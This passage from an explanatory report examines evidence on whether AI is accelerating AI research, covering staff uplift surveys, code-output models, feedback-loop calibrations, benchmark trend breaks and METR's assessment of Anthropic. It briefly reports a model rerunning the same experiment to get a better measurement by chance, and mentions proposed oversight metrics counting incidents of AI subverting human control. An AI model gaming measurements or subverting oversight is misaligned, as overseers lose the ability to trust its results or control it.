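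On one of these measures, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on respondents' memory, and the sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and the system card also reports a geometric mean of about four. An earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, who reported an average uplift of about 2.5, according to a comment under *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* on the forum LessWrong.

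Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict reading of the fourfold figure, in which Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost access to AI but could each work four hours for every hour they work now, at the same quality and without burning out. Few people answering a quick poll would have had this comparison in mind.

There are reasons to think staff overestimate uplift. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, overestimating the time it saved by 40 percentage points on average. Respondents may also base their estimates on the tasks they now do with AI rather than the tasks they would have done without it. Anthropic tried to prevent this by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but AI can still change which tasks they choose within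 a project.

People can also give AI too much credit for a result. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

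METR found similar exaggeration among the highest answers to its own survey. Seven respondents answered ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group it examined. It leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also do work that AI helps with less.

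The median participant also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This seems roughly consistent with a large uplift, but METR considers it weak evidence because most of the benefit goes to the employer and METR had only estimated the salaries.

For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about value. These respondents may judge a team's output more soberly than its members do.

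### From lines of code to research

Companies can measure code output without relying on people's opinions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

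The 80% share alone doesn't determine uplift. If AI writes 80% of the code and people write as much as before, output has risen fivefold, but if people hand over work they would otherwise have done, output might not rise at all. The eightfold increase is more informative, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would have been very unlikely to assign someone to the job for that long. More code can also create more work for reviewers, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

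The number of experiments can also be a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. After one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to try to get a better measurement by chance.

Kwa (2026) tries to work out what an eightfold rise in code means for research. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

Y = N^β × O^(1−β),

where N is the amount of code, O is the amount of all other work, and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

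This assumes that code and other work can substitute for each other to a particular degree. Kwa shows that the result hardly changes if the assumption is wrong. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two.

| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
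| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding much more productive to yield eight times as much code. When code can easily replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel at an eightfold increase, though they wouldn't at most other values.

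The result is much more sensitive to β. If coding had taken up 30% of researchers' time, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable.

AI may help more with low-stakes code than with code where mistakes are serious, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a figure near the middle of that range would make the true increase in Anthropic's code about 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

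The last step is to convert a researcher's output into the pace of research. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, the 2.83 uplift from eight times as much code makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

Anthropic's own conversion is much more conservative. In the system card, Anthropic infers that an uplift of about four makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and estimates that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If an uplift of 40 doubles the pace and the relationship is a power law, the exponent is about 0.19. The staff's reported uplift of four would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.1 using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

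Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its estimate, so outsiders can't tell whether an exponent of 0.19 or 0.55 is closer to the truth. The lower value is close to 0.2, the middle of the range Kwa used for labour in his forecasting model. The choice of exponent matters at least as much as whether the uplift is two or four.

### Who chooses the better next step

Most of these figures concern how research is carried out, but a feedback loop could become much stronger if AI also improved decisions about what to do. Anthropic tested whether Claude could improve such decisions, using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude,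 which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the human decision left room for improvement. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

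AI's win rate across all decisions therefore depends on how often researchers make weak choices. With win rates of 64% after weak choices and 20% after strong ones, AI would match the researchers overall only if about two thirds of their choices were weak. If one in ten were weak, AI would win about 24% of the time.

AI advice could still speed up research at that rate, provided researchers could tell when to follow it. The test doesn't measure whether researchers can tell, or how much time a better step would save. The judge was a version of Claude and may have preferred answers that resembled its own. These problems affect the comparison between models less than the comparison with people, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that AI's judgement is improving than that it is better than the researchers'.

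### A first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use the reported uplift in a rough test of whether the loop can sustain acceleration. They measure capability as e^ECI, where ECI is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The elasticity of capability to compute is then the slope of ECI against the natural logarithm of training compute, which they estimate at about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent increase in compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would add about 4.5 ECI points.

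Gaining one point therefore takes an increase in algorithmic efficiency of 1/6.5, or about 15%. If returns to research, r, are 1, such an increase takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can sustain acceleration only if a model that is one point better brings at least that much extra effort. Written as a condition on loop strength, with u for the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point,

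r × u × 6.5 > 1, so u > 0.15 when r is 1.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code and scores 16 points less. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift at that time and take the fourfold figure from the Mythos Preview system card as the present value. The average increase per point is then

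4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9%.

This is below the 15% threshold. The natural logarithm of 1.09 is about 0.086, so the loop strength is 1 × 0.086 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

The table shows how the result changes with other values for r and for the growth of research effort over the 16 points.

| Research effort after 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
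| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 times | 5.9% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 1.6 times | 2.9% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The threshold for the gain per point is about 31% when r is 0.5 and 8% when r is 2. An r of 2 is plausible if overall software progress is closer to tenfold a year than threefold. But the loop strength exceeds 1 only if research effort also rose fourfold, which is a generous assumption.

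Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the reported fourfold uplift very likely too high. It also applies only to the work of staff, while research effort includes experiments too. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the loop strength stays well below 1 even if r is 2.

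The average gain depends less on the starting point. If the uplift was already 1.3 in March 2025, as METR's survey respondents recalled, the gain falls from 9% to 7% per point. If AI was slowing developers down, as in METR's first trial, the gain rises to 10%.

The comparison also uses the uplift from Mythos Preview but the ECI score from Opus 4.8. If the correct distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 20 points instead of 16, the average would be 7%, and if the distance were 12 points, the average would be 12%.

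The capability elasticity would have to be about 11.5, rather than the estimated 6.5, for the fourfold case to reach the threshold with r at 1. The estimate could be wrong because the regression measures the effect of compute, which may differ from the effect of algorithms if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

### What the average hides

The 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, during which AI went from being of doubtful help to writing most of Anthropic's code. Whether the loop can now sustain acceleration depends on the gain from the latest point. If AI had no effect on research over the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last 8, the present gain would be a factor of 4^(1/8) per point, or about 19%, which is above the threshold when r is 1. A gain that rose steadily from zero would also have reached about 19% by the end.

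The available data suggest that the speedup has grown. Kwa reports that code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the increase came in the first half of 2026.

However, even an unchanged model can become more useful, and be used more, as people learn to work with agents and companies build tools around them. The calibration attributes all of this improvement to higher ECI scores, so it overstates the gain per point.

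Cunningham and colleagues think the value is probably increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also judges that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The two assessments aren't independent, because the second relies on the same calibration, which Whitfill and Cunningham call "very loose" and a first draft.

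### Spending on AI researchers

Another way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort is to look at spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effective AI labour is K × C^γ, where K is the compute used to run AI researchers, C is their capability, and γ describes how well more capable researchers substitute for a larger number of them. If a laboratory chooses its inputs to minimise costs, the elasticity of research effort to capability is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI.

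Past estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so raising a model's score by one ECI point has the same effect as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If running AI took 5% of research spending, research effort would rise by about 1% per point. To reach the 15% threshold that applies when r is 1, running AI would have to take half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

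This method gives a far weaker feedback loop than the survey-based calibration. Neither result is reliable. The estimates of γ come from older models and from two separate studies of different tasks. No laboratory has published the share of spending, so the 5% figure is only an illustration.

The closest available figure is that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold within six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of that compute.

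Such a rapid rise suggests that OpenAI expects AI to be much more useful for research than it was, but it doesn't show that research became 100 times, or even twice, as productive. The rise also casts doubt on the assumption that laboratories have already found the cheapest mix of inputs. If they are still adjusting that mix, current spending could understate how much research depends on AI. Spending could also overstate this dependence if staff are using agents on work of little value.

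### Data that could narrow the range

Companies already hold much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask them to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and how much AI contributes to research, for example the share of technical advances it produces.

Their list also includes the training compute of models released since 2024, because recent estimates of algorithmic progress depend on guesses about it. They want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior people, since total headcount also grows when a company hires salespeople. Measurements of efficiency at several training scales would show whether 6.5 is the right elasticity for algorithms as well as for compute.

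One proposal for measuring AI's direct contribution is to compare how progress on real training problems rises with spending on people, on agents, and on both together. METR's expenditure horizon makes part of this comparison, between people and agents, but on a small public contest. The same proposal includes interviewing research staff about where AI still falls short.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a wider set of metrics that also covers safety and oversight. To measure the extent of automation, they think companies could fairly easily track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending. Records of how researchers divide their time would take more work but would be useful for Kwa's estimate. At an eightfold rise in code, his model gives nearly the same uplift whether researchers spend 17% or 83%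 of their time coding. The share of time they spend coding would show how far code can substitute for other work, and so how much further uplift faster coding could bring.

Other metrics concern the effects of automation. Companies would use staff surveys and tests of AI's research skills to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. To track oversight, they would record where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, its permissions, and any incidents in which it subverts human control. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each has weaknesses. For instance, a growing role for AI in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also increasing.

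Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect it confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Outside organisations could estimate headcount and compute from public sources. They could also provide standard surveys and time-tracking software so that companies' figures are comparable.

The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, goes further and argues that policymakers should consider making such reports mandatory and standardised, with government funding for independent measurement. Laboratories use new systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen out of public view. According to the paper, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which indicators companies must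 report. Voluntary disclosures, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI, are incomplete and uneven.

The reports would cover bottlenecks and returns to research, the pace of progress and AI's part in it, and the oversight of AI systems used in research. The paper also asks policymakers to consider letting independent bodies carry out evaluations. Independent evaluation matters for figures such as the fourfold uplift, because a standard form would not make staff better at judging how they would have worked without AI.

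A randomised trial inside a laboratory could measure the missing elasticity more directly. Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that tests the benefit of extra capability instead of comparing AI with no AI. For example, a laboratory could give some teams early access to a new model while the others kept the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part.

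The effect should be large enough to detect if the loop is near its threshold. With r at 1, a model three ECI points better than its predecessor would have to raise research effort by almost 60%. If staff make up a third of that effort and experimental compute stays the same, staff output would have to rise about fourfold. The trial would still have to measure the value of the work, not just the time it took, and prevent each team's discoveries from affecting the other teams' results until the trial ended.

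## Looking for acceleration in the data

If AI is speeding up AI research, measures of overall progress should eventually rise faster than before. Several already have, but progress can speed up for many reasons, and a graph of capability doesn't show which ones caused it.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that, roughly 90% faster. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

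To check that these were real changes, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to each series, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence against a single straight line from 2023 onward in three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fitted best.

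A loop strong enough to sustain acceleration would steepen the curve gradually. One bend followed by a new straight line looks more like a single change in how developers train models. This is only modest evidence against such a loop, because steady growth and slowly accelerating growth look almost the same over a few years. The slope before the break is also uncertain, because Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with scores from before 2023. That leaves about 16 months of better data before the break.

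According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year on a scale that sets GPT-5 at 150. The newest score, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, is somewhat above that line, at 174 points according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so 14 points a year would have brought the frontier to about 168. Epoch's interval for a single model can span seven points, so it will take more models to show whether the trend has changed again.

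### Other causes of a faster slope

The timing makes it unlikely that AI's help with research caused the 2024 break. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, ten months after the ECI sped up, and METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers that spring.

The release of reasoning models fits the timing of the acceleration better. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, models without this training have gained only 6 points a year on the ECI. If AI had been making all research faster, those models should have improved faster too. However, developers may have lost interest in them, which could also explain the slow gains.

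A speed-up from reinforcement learning could be temporary. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year while the total stays the same. After two years, reinforcement learning takes up all of the training compute, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the total does.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates the lasting effect of such a temporary boost. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every 7 months, horizons would stay about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain of about two years of ordinary progress. In the post's scenario, progress slows in 2026, but the ECI shows no sign of that so far.

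Revenue growth has also accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This gives companies more money for chips, which could speed up progress even if AI did no research.

Growth in the companies' combined revenue can also speed up while each company's growth rate stays constant. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies start with revenues of 100 and 10 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

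### How much of the work AI does

A more direct approach is to track AI's part in the research and see whether progress speeds up as that part grows. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks only AI's part. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each month how much of the work AI did, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level request and a person approves the result.

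Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026. Its monthly share from March to August was 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. By August, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work, but no part of it was fully automated.

Anthropic acknowledges that it relied partly on its own models for the ratings. Anthropic checked the models' ratings against ratings by its staff. The two matched exactly in 59% of cases and differed by at most one level in 97%. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly just 35% of the time. Claude's ratings seem at least as reliable as a person's, but the boundaries between levels are evidently vague.

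A count of tasks above a boundary can also rise sharply while AI improves at a steady pace. In August 2025, AI was only assisting with most of the work. If many of those tasks moved up the scale at a similar pace, they would have reached the "leads" level within a few months of each other. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that AI became 26 times as useful.

The share also doesn't tell us how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35. AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher, unless people spend the time they save on checking AI's output. People also still make some of the most important decisions. In a separate map of 62 research tasks at leading laboratories, Epoch AI rated choosing what to work on, allocating compute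 and deciding what to release at only level 1.

### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

Anthropic has estimated the speed-up itself, and its evaluators have disputed the estimates. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected that the report's staff survey was too small and badly framed, and that the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research without fully automating it.

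The next risk report came in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

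In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

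Anthropic's later system cards moved towards METR's position. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) gives estimates of at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 card.

METR then published its own estimate, based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic and using AECI, the company's version of the ECI. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate was higher than the figure for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

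The statistical interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, since some of its later gains would then be catching up. It would be too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

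METR was confident that training compute had not grown any faster. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by a larger factor than overall progress. If compute and algorithms each contributed half of the original 15 points a year, compute would still contribute 7.5, and algorithms would have to contribute 21.5 of the present 29, nearly three times as much as before. If compute originally contributed two thirds, algorithms would now have to contribute almost four times as much as before.

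METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this was a rough guess. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The Indian Express reports that employees using the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, though METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence. This is far higher than the 1.7-fold speedup in progress, but the two figures need not conflict. If a 12-fold rise in productivity makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the speed of progress scales with productivity to the power of 0.21. That is close to the exponent of about 0.19 implied by Anthropic's April system card and to the 0.2 in Kwa's forecasting model.

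The timing weakens the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up. AECI began to rise faster in October 2025, but Claude still led only 1% of the research work in March 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But AI could have helped a good deal before it led any tasks, since Anthropic's code output per person was already 2.5 times its old level by the last quarter of 2025.

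Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

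### A jump or a loop

Naam, who doubts that METR's time horizon chart reflects real research, uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures to argue that progress has not sped up. Public data partly support him. Between March and August 2026, AI took the lead in a quarter of Anthropic's research, but the ECI frontier stayed close to its 14-point line. Zvi, who believes that progress is accelerating, concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate.

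Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds the opposite view. In September he urged AI companies to slow their pace, on the grounds that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. The unreleased models in METR's data are the main evidence for a steeper slope. If the steeper slope is real, the trend among the best public models should also steepen as these models are released. November's score of 174, from an Anthropic model, fits this prediction, but it is only one result.

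Even a confirmed doubling of the growth rate would not show that acceleration can sustain itself. When outside inputs keep growing, a loop strength of only 0.5 eventually doubles the rate, which then stays constant. According to Globaia, the newsletter Scheme makes the related point that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. Scheme forecasts superintelligence around 2030 if one larger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up is between 1.2 and 1.5.

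The AI Futures Project put METR's estimate into its own model on 10 November. The model projects that 2027 will see about two years of progress at the old rate if the present pace continues, or four to five if each gain speeds up the next. All six of the group's forecasters now expect an AI that matches the best human researchers during 2027. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of such a fast pace by this point below 4%. That is a very large revision to base on an estimate from one company's mostly redacted data, though METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration either.

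### Why a loop can stay hidden

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the slope of a benchmark curve can't settle the question. He describes the loop with a reproduction number, much like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here *a* is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of AI capability would bring if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is how much of this rise still benefits the next model after review, experiments and training, and σ is the rate at which improvements get harder to make as capability rises. R plays the same role as loop strength, with the same threshold of 1.

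The threshold does not correspond to any particular level of AI ability. Suppose a is 0.5, χ is 0.6 and σ is 0.4, so that R is 0.75. If the laboratory then clears a backlog of human reviews and χ rises to 0.9, R becomes 1.13 even though the model hasn't changed.

Burtsev warns that a self-amplifying process can begin long before anyone notices it. Suppose R is 1.1, a gain takes six months to feed back into research, and an extra gain would fade by 63% a year without feedback. Under Burtsev's equations, the extra gain then grows by about 7% a year and takes more than ten years to double. Doing more research speeds this up, but with the same delay the doubling time can't fall below 3.6 years. On a benchmark chart, the early years would look like ordinary progress.

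Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. More chips and staff bring gains sooner, but they also use up the easy improvements sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects leave R unchanged. In one of his simulations, AI without feedback reaches general intelligence after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback shortens these times to 21 and 74 years, even though R stays below 1 and the loop never amplifies itself.

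In another run, R rises modestly above 1 for a time and falls back below it well before AI reaches general intelligence. That is enough to bring the two dates forward to 13 and 25 years. No one has yet estimated a, χ or σ separately, so Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show different kinds of behaviour, and the runs are illustrations rather than forecasts.

He would therefore measure the links in the loop directly, including how much more productive research becomes when AI improves and how much of that benefit reaches the next model. The most informative sign of a strengthening loop would be that each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next gain than the previous one did.

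### Testing for a break

Before asking what caused a speed-up, a forecaster has to decide whether the series has departed from its past behaviour. Economists have a method for this that AI researchers could adapt. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a "takeoff tracker" that checks 12 economic indicators for signs of explosive growth. It builds on a 2021 paper in which Nordhaus proposed tests for an economic singularity and concluded that one was not near.

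For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight line to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. Their model allows deviations from the line to persist from year to year, because one good year for the economy often follows another. If it treated every deviation as independent, an ordinary run of good years would look like a break in the trend.

They then use the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories, refit the model to each one to account for uncertainty about the trend, and simulate the years after 2019. This gives a range of values that could have occurred without any structural change. They count an actual one-year average above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages as strong evidence of takeoff, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

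In June 2026, seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity was neutral, and the researchers saw no decisive evidence of takeoff.

The two strong results were capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years and kept rising. They count as strong evidence because the test compares new values with the trend's level in 2010, not with the trend extended to the present. The researchers chose this comparison so that a persistent rise would count. For AI capability, which was rising quickly long before AI could help with research, the same choice would produce strong evidence almost automatically. A test for feedback should instead extend the earlier trend and check whether new models are above it.

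The number of series researchers check also matters. If 12 unrelated indicators each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 46%. The risk also rises when analysts examine a single series but choose the date of the break after seeing the data.

The Stanford test has about 22 years of data from before the period it examines, while the ECI has only 16 months of reasonably reliable scores before April 2024. Simulated histories based on the ECI's short record would vary widely. The tracker also measures the economy, not AI research. A feedback loop inside a few laboratories could run for some time before it affected national output, and a boom in data centre construction could raise several indicators without any feedback loop.

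### What each explanation predicts

If progress depends only on compute and staff, it should speed up or slow down as their growth does, regardless of how much of the work AI does. A laboratory where AI leads half the research should then improve its algorithms no faster than one with the same staff and compute where AI leads a tenth.

If AI also contributes to algorithmic progress, algorithms should improve faster than compute and staff can explain, and the unexplained part should grow as AI does more of the work. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this pattern. But expanding reinforcement learning from a low base could produce the same unexplained progress, as could catching up with rivals. The first effect should fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, and the second once Anthropic has caught up. AI's contribution should hold steady or grow as models improve,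 unless another part of the research becomes a bottleneck.

The clearest test of self-sustaining acceleration would come if compute and staff stopped growing. The table applies the Jones law to that case, assuming algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year until then. As before, β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

| Time after inputs stop growing | No feedback, β = 1 | No feedback, β = 0.3 | Loop strength 0.56, β = 1 | Loop strength 1.2, β = 1 |
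|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3-fold a year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 year | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 3 years | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 25-fold |

Growth rises only in the last column. A slow decline in growth wouldn't prove that feedback exists, since growth falls more slowly with no feedback and a β of 0.3 than with a loop strength of 0.56 and a β of 1.

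A forecaster watching only the ECI could easily miss the difference. Suppose the ECI rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, while training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The index then rises by 17.6 points a year, slightly faster than its actual pace. If compute stops growing, the pace drops immediately to 7.1 points a year, whatever the strength of the loop. Even with a loop strength of 1.2, the index needs about 2.7 years to return to its old pace. For most of that time, progress would appear to have stalled, so the test has to measure algorithmic efficiency separately.

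Training compute is still growing about fivefold a year, so no laboratory has faced these conditions yet. A laboratory could imitate them on a small scale by keeping one team's staff and chips fixed for a year or two while giving the team each new model as it arrives. The team would have to work without discoveries from the rest of the laboratory, or its progress would partly reflect everyone else's growing resources.
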